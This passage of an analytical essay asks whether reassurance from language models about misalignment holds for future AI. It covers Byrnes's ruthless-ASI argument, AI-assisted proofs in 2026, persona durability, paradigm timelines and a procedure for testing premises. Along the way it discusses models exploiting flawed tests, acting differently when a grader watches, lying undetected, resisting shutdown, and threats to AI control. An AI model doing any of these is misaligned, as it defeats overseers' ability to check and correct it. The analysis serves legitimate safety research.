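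The blackmail experiments give only weak support to the claim that any capable AI would resist shutdown, because every model tested had learned from human writing. A better test would take an agent that had learned entirely from reward, reward it only for its task, and give it a chance to prevent its own shutdown.

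## Whether reassurance from language models carries over to later AI, 2023–2026

Much of the evidence for optimism about misalignment comes from language models. They usually understand what people mean and do it, and optimists such as Pope credit this largely to pretraining on human text. Since 2023 several pessimists have replied that this optimism is itself paradigm-bound, because it may be justified for language models but still be a poor guide to later AI. Critics had made the same complaint about the paperclip story, which assumed a machine with a written goal.

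### The claim that current models supply almost no evidence

The most far-reaching version of this reply was posted on the Alignment Forum in 2023. According to the post, humans are the only known beings that can model the world in detail, make long plans and hide their intentions. People whose values differ only slightly have often fought to the death, so a machine with the same abilities and more computing power could be extremely dangerous. The language models of the time indeed did no such plotting, and would not do so even if developers made them a thousand times larger, so in the post's view they are not the kind of system people were worried about. Similarly, studying the scripted enemies in an old video game would not show how a language model works, although people call both AI.

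On this view, the same limitation makes language models safe and stops them from founding new sciences. AI companies want machines that can found new sciences, so they will look for a way to remove the limitation. In the argument's example, a researcher correctly concludes that language models are safe, then makes a small change that greatly improves the design. The researcher goes on believing that AI is safe, without noticing that the change removed the reason for believing it.

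Critics answered that the comparison with humans can support the opposite conclusion, since most humans care about others and don't try to destroy the world. They also rejected the sharp distinction between AI that is generally intelligent and AI that isn't. A system as useful as a language model might have been as wilful as a chimpanzee, which does little for anyone unless it gets something in return. Language models aren't like that, which is some evidence about how much ability a system can have without strong goals of its own. Another critic gave a 15 per cent chance that AI could automate research while doing all its serious planning in written reasoning that people can read. The argument's author conceded that current models provide some evidence about how training shapes a network.

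If the argument's defenders define general intelligence to include a capacity for hidden scheming, no harmless model qualifies, and no observation of a real system can count against them. But the argument also implies that language models will not found new sciences or transform technology, which could turn out to be false. If a model trained as models were in 2023 did so and still behaved well, it would show that a model can exceed the supposed limit on ability without becoming dangerous.

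Training has changed since then, which makes the test harder to interpret. Today's leading models, which have gone through RLVR, can do much more than the models of 2023, and models trained this way have also exploited flawed tests that older models did not. A defender could call them a halfway case, in which both limits have begun to weaken. That is a reasonable reading, but a defender who adopts it must give up the claim that current models supply almost no evidence, because a halfway case is evidence about models in which those limits have weakened further.

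### Where a system gets its abilities

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI designed like the human brain, is as pessimistic but more precise. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he accepts that the good behaviour of language models is evidence about language models. He then asks where a system gets its abilities. Random actions almost never produce a mathematical proof or a successful company, so when an AI produces one, something must explain how it found the right actions.

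*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), also by Byrnes, argues that only two explanations work in practice. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

One is consequentialism, in which the AI searches for actions that will bring about some future state, as reinforcement learning agents and planning programs do. Byrnes thinks such systems are ruthless by default, because their designers built them to reach an objective by any available means. Given the objective "it's good if the human is happy", such a system would try to make the human's happiness as certain as possible, perhaps with drugs. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", because a reward that depends on what the supervisor sees is the same for honesty and undetected lying.

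The other explanation is imitative learning, in which an AI learns to predict what a skilled human would do and then does it. Because the humans it copies are mostly not ruthless, the AI tends to acquire their ordinary decency along with their skills.

Byrnes stresses that this kind of learning is strange and that nothing like it happens in people. When a language model in pretraining sees that the next letter is "a", the adjustment that improves its prediction also makes it more likely to write "a". Someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want ice cream or want to be like Ahmed. On Byrnes's account, humans imitate one another because they want to, and that desire comes from rewards inside the brain. An AI that learned as brains do would treat people's behaviour as information about the world. It would have no reason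 to copy their kindness unless its designers gave it something like human social instincts, which he says nobody yet knows how to write in code.

Byrnes concludes that one of two things will happen. Language models may keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case they will never get far beyond what humans have already written, and superintelligence will come from a different paradigm that relies on consequentialism. Or someone will take language models far beyond human data, which he thinks is possible only by making them powerful consequentialists. Either way, he argues, what made language models decent will be gone by the time superintelligence arrives. He expects the new paradigm, but says it hardly matters to the argument which of the two happens.

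Even someone who rejects this conclusion can use the question about abilities as a test, by checking whether the AI in the evidence and the AI in the conclusion get their abilities from the same source. A chat model's good behaviour is strong evidence about another model that learned mainly from text, but weak evidence about one that learned mainly from reward. The test applies equally to pessimistic evidence. The boat that circled for points got all its abilities from reward, so its behaviour is better evidence about Byrnes's brain-like AI than about a chatbot.

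He needs more support for his claim that imitation and consequentialism are the only sources of impressive abilities. The claim leaves out symbolic AI programs, whose abilities came from the programmers who wrote them by hand, though nobody expects to write a superintelligence that way. One reader also pointed out that people constantly learn from things that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor obviously a search for ways to get what they want.

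The premise that consequentialists are ruthless by default assumes more than it appears to, and Byrnes himself qualifies it. He doesn't think a superintelligence must care only about future outcomes. A person can sincerely want to be a good friend, and use all their intelligence to be one, without treating friendship as a means to some later result. He criticizes others for assuming that advanced AI will be a pure consequentialist. His own prediction of ruthlessness therefore depends less on search itself than on the current engineering practice, which he hopes to change, of normally basing rewards on what an AI visibly does.

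### An invented example in bits

In 2025 Byrnes estimated that imitation was 99 per cent of the explanation for a language model's competent behaviour, and post-training the rest. He supported this with a "somewhat-made-up example" of a model asked for a difficult proof. Its chance of answering correctly is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, and each stage of training raises it.

One can measure each stage's contribution in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance of success. The number of bits is log₂(chance after ÷ chance before).

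| Stage | Chance of success afterwards | Increase | Bits | Share of all bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ times | 156.1 | 95% |
| RLHF | 1% | 10 times | 3.3 | 2% |
| RLVR | 30% | 30 times | 4.9 | 3% |

Pretraining supplies about 95 per cent of the bits, not 99. He made the numbers up, so the difference itself is unimportant, but it shows how much the share depends on the starting figure. A model that picks at random from 100,000 word fragments has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a particular ten-fragment answer and a 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ chance of producing a particular hundred-fragment answer. If the later stages stay the same, pretraining's share rises to 99.5 per cent for the longer answer, even though RLVR has done as much as before. Much of the bit count reflects how hard it is to write a long piece of sensible text by accident.

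Apart from the example, Byrnes bases his estimate on how little he thinks post-training changes the network. RLHF makes relatively small changes, and developers often add a penalty that keeps the network close to its pretrained state. RLVR uses more computing power, but he thinks most of that goes into generating attempts, with few adjustments to the network. He therefore describes post-training as favouring some of the model's existing patterns of behaviour over others. He warned that this might stop being true if developers did much more RLVR. A reader of his 2026 essay replied that they were already doing more, so studies of earlier models might soon be out of date.

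Even if the share were exactly 99 per cent, it wouldn't settle what an AI is trying to do. A pretrained model can write as an honest assistant or as a treacherous one, and learning to do either took a huge number of bits. If it writes as each half the time, one more bit of selection is enough to make it always write as the same one.

Byrnes's own account of training allows for this. He divides a model's behaviour into niceness that stays nice, niceness that would turn to betrayal if the opportunity arose, and everything else, such as grumpy or incoherent replies. RLHF removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour but can't distinguish between the two kinds of niceness, so their ratio stays the same. RLVR rewards success by any means, which he thinks favours the treacherous kind. If the sincere kind is twelve times as common after pretraining, RLVR has to favour the treacherous kind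 twelvefold to make them equally common. That takes 3.6 bits, less than the 4.9 bits RLVR supplied in the example of the proof.

Those 4.9 bits were for solving a problem, and nobody knows how many of them would affect the model's character. Training on good character could shift the ratio the other way with just as few bits. So the large share of bits from pretraining is a good reason to think a model's abilities came from human text, but not to think its motives would stay the same after a little more training.

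### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Byrnes's claim that language models will stay close to human knowledge is easier to test than his claim about ruthlessness. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he wrote that language models would never scale to superintelligence, even with RLVR. He thought there was a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody had yet discovered. To explain how such an important idea could remain undiscovered, he compared it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found despite a million-dollar prize. Armstrong and colleagues had used the same problem as an example of progress that needs insight.

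Seventeen months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed within a day that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran it through several independent checking programs.

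Few people expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. In March, Tao explained that mathematicians prize such problems because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In 2025, a solution to this problem would have been a reasonable example of something "way beyond" the human-written record.

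Other open problems had been solved earlier in the year. Williams recounts that OpenAI announced in May that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which carried the same million-dollar prize as the Riemann hypothesis, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. A model could not have copied the Navier-Stokes solution from its training text, because the problem was still open.

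These results refute the simple version of the claim, that a language model can only recombine what people already know. They also weaken Byrnes's expectation that language models will be only a helpful research tool in the search for a new paradigm. A model that can help settle problems like these might also help find a new learning algorithm. Byrnes considered this possibility in 2025 and argued that it would not be reassuring, because a well-behaved language model could then invent its more dangerous successor.

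The evidence against his more careful version is weaker, because people still guided some of the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a smaller new result about the Riemann zeta function while trying. The paper, Claude (2026), credits the model with the argument and a human colleague with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

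It is also too early to know how much new thinking the Riemann proof contains. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports Alpöge saying that the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. Williams notes that its length and rough state make it impossible to tell whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

Byrnes has also proposed a harder test than any single theorem, which is to seal millions of language models in a box with a simulated world and open it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans started without writing and invented farming, science and industry with no one to teach them, and he thinks language models as we know them could not do anything comparable. A model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, but Byrnes doubts that it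 has learned how the person came to understand the subject, in a form it could use on a subject nobody has invented. His other, more practical test is whether an AI can found a company and build it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help, which he wrote in 2025 that no existing AI could do. Because he named these achievements in advance, he can't easily dismiss them if an AI later accomplishes them.

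Mathematics may also be a special case. A proof checker can verify a model's proof without any human example, so it is an ideal source of reward. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's darker view that the methods should generalize to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams and Yudkowsky disagree about how far the skill extends, but both connect it to checkable success. If that connection is right, the results fit Byrnes's other possibility, in which developers take language models past human data by training them on consequences.

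He would then expect the models to become ruthless, but there is a little evidence against this from mathematics. In 2026 AI became very good at finding bugs in the programs that check Lean proofs, and some people worried that an AI asked for a proof would exploit such a bug instead of doing the work. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this unless somebody explicitly asked it to. Breitner develops checking programs for Lean, so he is well placed to hear about such attempts. Still, an agent that cared only about passing the check would also write an honest proof whenever that was easier than finding a bug. The cheating on puzzles and coding tests described earlier involved loopholes that were much easier to find.

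The Riemann hypothesis also appears in an older story about misalignment, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove it converts the solar system into computing equipment. Claude helped to prove it without doing anything like that. This refutes a premise some readers may have added to the story, that only an AI powerful enough to take over the solar system could solve such a problem. It doesn't refute Bostrom, whose story was about a superintelligence with the proof as its final goal.

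### Whether human-like goals survive further training

Several readers of Byrnes's 2026 essay accepted that superintelligence will have to be consequentialist but denied that it must be ruthless. Humans are consequentialists too, and social instincts restrain most of them. A language model that starts out with human-like goals might keep those goals while reinforcement learning makes it better at achieving them. One reader thought developers had a more than 50 per cent chance of preserving a model's good character through this kind of training, but was less confident about superintelligence.

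Byrnes replied that the good character would be diluted. An AI that keeps making discoveries has to keep changing its network to store them, and it needs some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If it keeps whatever seems right, its errors will build up. If it keeps whatever works, what works becomes its real objective, and over time almost everything in the network will come from that objective.

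The reader answered that developers can add more character training as the AI learns, which would stop its share of the total from shrinking towards zero. If a model gets one unit of character training at the start and then 99 units of other learning, character training falls to 1 per cent of the total. If developers also make it 5 per cent of every later batch, its share never falls below 5 per cent. But nobody knows whether 5 per cent is enough when the other 95 per cent rewards success by any means. The reader also suggested that a model would interpret new experiences in the light of its existing values, as people do, and so reinforce them. That could work, but a model with bad values would reinforce those in the same way.

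Byrnes assumes here that what the AI learns from consequences will work against its character. Shen's experiment, in which a penalty prevented most violations, suggests that whether it does depends on the reward. The dilution argument is therefore strongest for violations that nobody can detect, which are the ones that matter most in a very capable system.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), an essay by Bostock, gives a different reason for doubt. Bostock assumes that the persona selection model is roughly right, meaning that training picks out a character the AI learned from text. A persona can then guide both which actions an AI thinks of and which it chooses. If a baby is crawling between a robot and the coffee machine, a robot with a friendly persona won't think of kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up. The training text contains plenty of friendly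 people and babies, so the AI has learned what such a character would do.

But the training text contains no real superintelligence. As reinforcement learning takes the model beyond human understanding, it will form concepts that no human character ever had, and it will have to work out how a kind person would feel about them. Bostock illustrates this with nonsense words, asking what a virtuous Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". People who became more intelligent would also face new questions, but they would extend their values through human learning and reflection, while an AI would do so by solving large numbers of programming and mathematics problems. Bostock expects the two processes to lead to different values, and thinks that even a small difference would be fatal.

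One commenter replied that humans who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either. Selecting embryos might be fairly safe but could raise intelligence only to a limited degree, and directly altering adult brains might damage people's values much as RLVR could damage an AI's. So the comparison is unfair unless Bostock specifies how humans would improve themselves.

Another commenter doubted that the missing examples matter much. The commenter argued that a model's motives probably carry over from one stage of training to the next, and that it doesn't suddenly notice it has become superintelligent and start guessing what a superintelligence would do. Because the training text is full of rebellious servants and AIs, the commenter worried instead about a persona that had resented its work all along and had hidden this while it was weak. This danger is more familiar,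 and developers could look for it in their current models.

Bostock's argument gives a good reason not to assume that a persona will extend to situations far outside its training. Concluding that the result would be fatal also requires assuming that human values are fragile, which Grace had questioned by pointing out that neural networks don't leave the nose off the faces they generate. Her reply is limited here because those networks were trained on a great many faces, while no model has been trained on examples of a benevolent superintelligence. Researchers could already test part of Bostock's argument in subjects where some models exceed human experts, by checking whether the models' judgement of what is acceptable gets worse as they pass the best human work.

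### When a new paradigm might arrive

If the reassuring evidence is about language models, it matters how long AI will continue to be based on them. Some sceptics say that AI as capable as humans will need a new paradigm and must therefore be far off. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean such AI is far off.

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose *s* years have passed since the last breakthrough of the relevant size, and that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between that breakthrough and the next. There is a 25 per cent chance that it falls in the last quarter of the gap, and in that case the time left is at most a third of the time already gone. In general,

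chance of a new paradigm within *t* years = *t* / (*s* + *t*),

which is 25 per cent when *t* = *s*/3 and 50 per cent when *t* = *s*.

Alexander applies the rule to deep learning, which he dates to 2010, and to the transformer, the network design behind language models, which dates from 2017. He also lists training models to reason in writing before they answer, in 2024, as a landmark. He doesn't work out an estimate from it, but the same rule gives one.

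| Last breakthrough of the relevant size | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

The estimate depends heavily on which breakthrough one counts. Someone who thinks the next step must be as large as the multi-layer neural network, which Alexander dates to 1967, would get a 25 per cent chance within about 20 years. The right comparison depends on what language models lack, which can't be worked out from the formula. Someone who thinks they lack only a better memory will expect a change much sooner than Byrnes, who thinks a different kind of learning algorithm is needed and guessed in 2025 that AI with fully human abilities was 5 to 25 years away.

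The formula also gives the chance of any breakthrough of a certain size, while the sceptics were talking about the particular one that leads to human-level AI. The next change as large as the transformer might solve a different problem, so Alexander's figures are too high as estimates of the chance that human-level AI will arrive by a given date, unless any big advance would be enough. But any change of paradigm, including one that leads nowhere near superintelligence, matters for how long the evidence from language models stays relevant.

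Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the rule predicts. The number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI is starting to help them, though the easiest ideas may be gone. Companies also have the computing power to scale up a promising method quickly, whereas five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. But he says progress could be delayed because companies have little reason to risk money on other methods as long as larger language models keep getting better.

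A new paradigm could replace the old one gradually. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that developers would probably use language models as components of a system that plans and learns from reward, and that many safety methods would work on both. He called such a transition continuous. Byrnes had found this baffling, because he thought a language model and a game-playing planner such as DeepMind's MuZero needed completely different safety work. The two were partly discussing different things. Greenblatt meant that abilities would improve without a sudden jump, which is compatible with a large change in where those abilities come from. Developers would have more time to notice that change if the transition were gradual, but they would have no particular reason to look for it if test scores rose smoothly.

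## A procedure for finding dependent premises, scored against past arguments

Noticing when an argument has lost a premise requires knowing beforehand which premises to watch. Intelligence analysts and military planners have a similar problem, because they can easily keep relying on beliefs after they stop being true. Both groups have developed routines for finding such beliefs.

### Routines from intelligence and the army

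US intelligence agencies use a group of methods called structured analytic techniques. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends them for handling ambiguous information and "the inherent limitations of the human mind". One of them is the Key Assumptions Check, which an online guide of the same name divides into four steps. Analysts write down their current conclusion, list every stated or unstated premise it needs, ask why each premise must be true, and keep only those the conclusion can't do without. They also note what information would prove each remaining premise wrong. Along the way, they ask whether an assumption could have been true in the past but is less so now, which is the right question to ask about a paradigm-bound premise.

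The guide's example is the search for a sniper around Washington in 2002. Investigators assumed they were looking for a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. A credible witness had reported the van, but more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the suburbs. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet Caprice. Whoever chose this example already knew the answer, so it illustrates the check but can't show how often it works.

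Nobody seems to know how often the Key Assumptions Check works. Artner, Girven and Bruce found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the agencies had made little effort to test any of these techniques. The few experiments had mixed results. One study found that structured testing of hypotheses made analysts much more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. Other researchers found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred. None of these experiments tested the Key Assumptions Check by itself.

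*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method developed at RAND, a research organization, for the US Army. The Cold War had just ended, and the army could no longer plan by extending current trends. Planners start with the assumptions behind an existing plan. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail before a chosen date. Planners then choose signposts, events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.

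Dewar and colleagues tried this on a draft army doctrine and found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One unstated assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine made little sense without such weapons. The doctrine depended much less on the assumption that the army would fight alongside other countries' forces, because the army would operate in much the same way if it fought alone. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book about the method, Dewar calls the assumptions that planners should watch "load-bearing". Likewise, even a dozen outdated premises don't weaken an argument about AI if none of them is load-bearing.

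The planners found the assumption about weapons partly by noticing that the doctrine relied on the weapons in many places but did not cover what to do if they failed. Readers can examine an argument about AI for similar omissions. Armstrong and colleagues' 2014 paper, for example, left out machines that learn their concepts from text.

Dewar and colleagues say that planners need to set a date because every assumption fails eventually, so a list of vulnerable assumptions with no time limit would include all of them and be useless. They also warn against dismissing a change as irrelevant. Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch, decided it was a curiosity, and lost much of their market to Japan. The Dartmouth proposers nearly made the same mistake with neural networks.

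### A checklist for reassuring arguments

In 2022 the researcher Adam Shimi brought a related idea to AI alignment. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and two colleagues had urged sociologists to keep questioning the assumptions behind their own theories and methods, and called this attitude epistemological vigilance. In Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which he wrote while working at that AI company, Shimi listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make safely but that he thought alignment researchers could not:

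- The problem has known limits, as a bridge has a maximum load.
- Researchers can experiment on the thing they want to understand.
- They can fail and safely try again.
- The system's future behaviour will resemble its average behaviour now.
- They can study the system apart from its surroundings.
- The system responds to an intervention in a straightforward way, and doesn't find another route to the same result.

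This list is useful for checking a reassuring argument. For example, someone who expects developers to fix problems as they appear is assuming that developers can fail and try again.

But most of Shimi's own reasons depend on a hidden premise, that the AI in question reshapes the world too powerfully for anyone to interrupt it. Developers of chat models could experiment on their systems directly and correct them after failures. His doubt about straightforward responses applies more widely, since Højmark and colleagues later found that versions of o3 changed their behaviour according to their estimates of what a grader wanted. Shimi wouldn't necessarily object to this criticism, since he invited people to argue that some of the assumptions hold and was worried only about researchers who never consider them.

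Pessimists need a checklist as well. They often assume that the AI has one goal, that the goal stays the same as the AI becomes more capable, and that the AI will resist correction.

### What podcast guests leave unstated

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) measured how often people leave premises unstated when they discuss the risks of AI. They studied the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include AI researchers and company leaders, from April 2018 to March 2026. They first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

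Language models did most of the analysis. DeepSeek and Claude separately summarized what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, and GPT-4.1 combined the two summaries. DeepSeek and Claude then each listed the guest's conclusions, the premises behind them and how the premises fitted together. They assumed the guest was being coherent and added any unstated premise the argument needed. GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced the final one.

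The researchers kept 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. Guests had left at least one premise unstated in 76 per cent of cases. The share depended heavily on the type of premise:

| Type of premise | What it is about | Share left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | 42.5% |
| Definitional | What a word covers | 39.7% |
| Causal | What leads to what | 32.3% |
| Factual | What is or was the case | 9.1% |
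| Forecast | What will happen | 4.9% |

To check the extraction, two doctoral students worked through thirty of the summaries by hand and compared their results with the models'. In the first round, in November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of the models' 109 chains of reasoning, and the students found arguments that the models had missed. After the researchers improved the system, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. However, the second round used the same thirty summaries, so it doesn't show how well the improved system handles new ones. The students also worked from model-written summaries, so they could not have noticed anything lost from the original conversations.

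Koçak and colleagues next paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted. They called a conflict a root if settling the other conflicts would not remove it. Causal premises and forecasts were especially contentious. Causal premises made up 28.6 per cent of the premises but 40.1 per cent of the roots, and forecasts made up 10.7 per cent of the premises but 25.7 per cent of the roots. Factual claims were less contentious, making up 38.6 per cent of the premises but 19.0 per cent of the roots. Values accounted for only 11.1 per cent of the roots.

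Causal premises are therefore a good place to start looking for premises that depend on a paradigm. They are often about how an AI works or how people control it, guests leave about a third of them unstated, and the two sides often disagree about them. These numbers come from one podcast with many technical guests, and a study of politicians or the general public might find more conflict over values.

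The researchers chose not to judge whether the premises were true, and they didn't ask which kinds of AI each premise fits. One optimistic argument they found is that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people, because people design it and it did not evolve. Someone can extract that premise correctly without noticing that "design" means something different for a hand-written program than for a trained network.

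### One procedure

A simple way to find a dependent premise, called the substitution test here, is to replace the kind of AI that the premise names or implies with another kind and check whether the premise is still true. Garfinkel did much the same in 2018 when he compared the classic disaster scenario with machine learning. The argument about design rests on the premise that people design AI. The programmers of a hand-written planner choose its goal, so it is reasonable to conclude that it has no drives they didn't give it. The developers of a trained network design the training, but they don't choose everything the network learns. The premise is true of both systems, but it supports the conclusion only for the planner.

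The methods described so far and the tests from earlier disputes fit together into one procedure:

1. Write down the conclusion and every premise it needs, including the unstated ones. Suppose that each premise is false, and cross it off if the conclusion would be just as well supported.
2. Try each remaining premise on at least four kinds of AI, such as a hand-written planner, an agent trained only on reward, a chat model trained on human text and ratings, and a language-model agent with a large amount of RLVR. Mark the premise true, false or untested for each.
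3. Apply whichever earlier tests fit. Check that important words keep one meaning throughout, and replace suggestive words with the mechanism they refer to. Try the same form of argument on a case where the answer is known. If a premise relies on history, imagine that history going slightly differently. Check that the AI in the evidence and the AI in the conclusion get their abilities from the same source.
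4. For each important premise, name an observation that would show that it has lapsed, and a date by which to look for it.
5. Ask somebody who doubts the conclusion, or at least did not write the argument, to repeat the work.

If a premise is false for one kind of AI, the conclusion should be limited to the other kinds. A premise marked untested for a kind of AI needs evidence from that kind.

A weakness of step 2 is that people can substitute only the kinds of AI they can think of. A careful reader in 1965 could have tried Dreyfus's claims on a neural network, but probably wouldn't have thought of one that learns to predict most of the text on the internet. It helps to include at least one kind that nobody has built, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects.

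The outside reader in step 5 comes from Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which argues that researchers should treat a claim that an AI is safe as a conjecture, try hard to refute it, and have somebody independent check it. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine contained a substantial discussion of their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie classified the papers alone. Still, admitting in general terms that one might be wrong is much easier than having someone else look for the mistake. The experiments with devil's advocates suggest choosing a reader who has real doubts, because an appointed critic may only make everyone else more confident.

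### The argument from gradual progress

One argument that Koçak and colleagues extracted comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In short, he argues that superintelligence will arrive gradually, through systems that are each somewhat smarter than the last. He concludes that engineers can start with systems about as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they work upwards, which makes the catastrophic risks manageable.

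The language models listed 15 premises in LeCun's full argument and marked all of them as stated. The short version needs at least three more to reach its conclusion:

- Engineers can tell at each stage whether the guardrails work.
- They can build adequate guardrails for the next system before people rely on it.
- People can recover if a guardrail fails.

LeCun supports the premise about recovery separately, by arguing that people could use well-behaved AI systems against rogue ones. He gives less attention to the premise that engineers can tell whether guardrails work. The argument fails without that premise, because gradual progress doesn't help engineers who can't see their mistakes.

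| Kind of AI | How engineers add a guardrail | Can they tell whether it works? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written planner | They write a rule that excludes certain actions | Largely, because they can read the rule, though it may not cover every harmful action |
| Agent trained only on reward | They subtract reward for violations | Only for violations they can detect |
| Chat model | They train it on human ratings and give it instructions | Usually, by testing it on conversations like those it will have |
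| Language-model agent with much RLVR | They combine instructions, ratings and penalties | Only if it behaves the same way when it doesn't expect anyone to check |

LeCun said that engineers could build guardrails such as "obey humans" into what he calls objective-driven AI, but that language models are not controllable in this way. His argument is therefore strongest for a kind of AI that he wants people to build. Someone who repeats it to reassure people about language models has left out the condition that the AI be objective-driven, much as the Alignment Forum's entry on the paperclip story left out Bostrom's condition about a top goal.

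The word "works" also has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a guardrail works if the system doesn't break the rule in tests. In the strong sense, the system also doesn't break it in use, even when nobody would find out. Engineers observe that guardrails work in the weak sense, but the conclusion requires that they work in the strong sense.

LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades without first finding a general theory of safety. The turbojet is a fair precedent for machines that run the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so repeated testing gave regulators false confidence. Step-by-step testing therefore relies on the machine behaving the same way when it isn't being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, so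 the case doesn't show that an AI would learn to do the same.

He also argues from history that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. A counterfactual check weakens this premise considerably. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, nobody would cite history as evidence that countermeasures arrive in time. Anyone who can look back on a long record of recoverable mistakes must live in a world that recovered from them.

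Someone who relies on the argument should next choose a signpost for the premise that developers can tell whether guardrails work. Suppose developers give an agent the same 1,000 tasks twice, once with signs that somebody will check the results and once without. If the agent breaks a rule in 2 tasks when it expects a check and in 100 when it doesn't, ordinary tests have missed 98 per cent of its violations, and the premise no longer holds for that agent. Developers could repeat the comparison for every new model until the end of 2028, for example, and then reconsider the argument.

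Dewar and colleagues warned planners to make sure a signpost is not the result of deliberate deception. They were thinking of foreign armies, but the warning also applies to an AI that might recognize the comparison as another test. Finding no difference would therefore be only moderate evidence for the premise, while a large difference would be strong evidence against it.

So the argument from gradual progress holds in a narrower form. It is a good argument about AI with readable rules and a reasonable one about chat models. For language-model agents trained with a lot of RLVR, its strength depends on how well developers can detect violations, which they have to keep measuring.

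Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. One of his premises is that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere, which makes any guarantee impossible. This fits a program that rewrites itself better than a language model whose weights stay fixed after training, although a model that writes the code for its successor comes closer. He also uses "control" in a very strong sense, comparing it to keeping extremely complex software free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never fall either, and people sensibly use bridges. Yampolskiy answers that nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe. That is a good reason to demand a much lower risk than we accept for bridges, but his argument doesn't show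 how high the risk is.

### How the tests have done so far

The disputes described earlier give some idea of how well these tests work. In the table below, a hit means someone documented a weak premise before events exposed it. A miss means people using one of the tests overlooked such a premise. A false alarm means people dismissed a premise that later turned out to matter. The scoring is this report's own.

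| Who, and when | Test | Premise | What happened later | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues on Omohundro, 2014 | Known case (humans) | Capable agents become utility maximizers | Language models became very capable without clearly doing so | Hit |
| Garfinkel on the classic scenario, 2018 | Substitution | Machines will struggle to learn preferences that nobody can write down | By 2023 GPT-4 could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly | Hit |
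| Byrnes, a sceptic about language models, on his own estimate, 2025 | Source of abilities | Training after pretraining adds little to a model's abilities | Models with more RLVR helped to solve famous open problems in 2026 | Hit, provisionally |
| Armstrong and colleagues in their own conclusions, 2014 | Search for hidden assumptions | Machines get their concepts and goals from programmers who encode them | Language models learned concepts from text | Miss |
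| Turner in his own argument about reward, 2022 | Replacing a word with its mechanism | Reward-seeking has to start before a network has a concept of reward | Language models had already learned about reward from text when reinforcement learning began | Miss |
| Belrose and Pope in their own optimistic estimate, 2024 | Known case (overfitting) | A network can't easily carry out the long reasoning that scheming requires | Reasoning models wrote out their intermediate steps | Miss |
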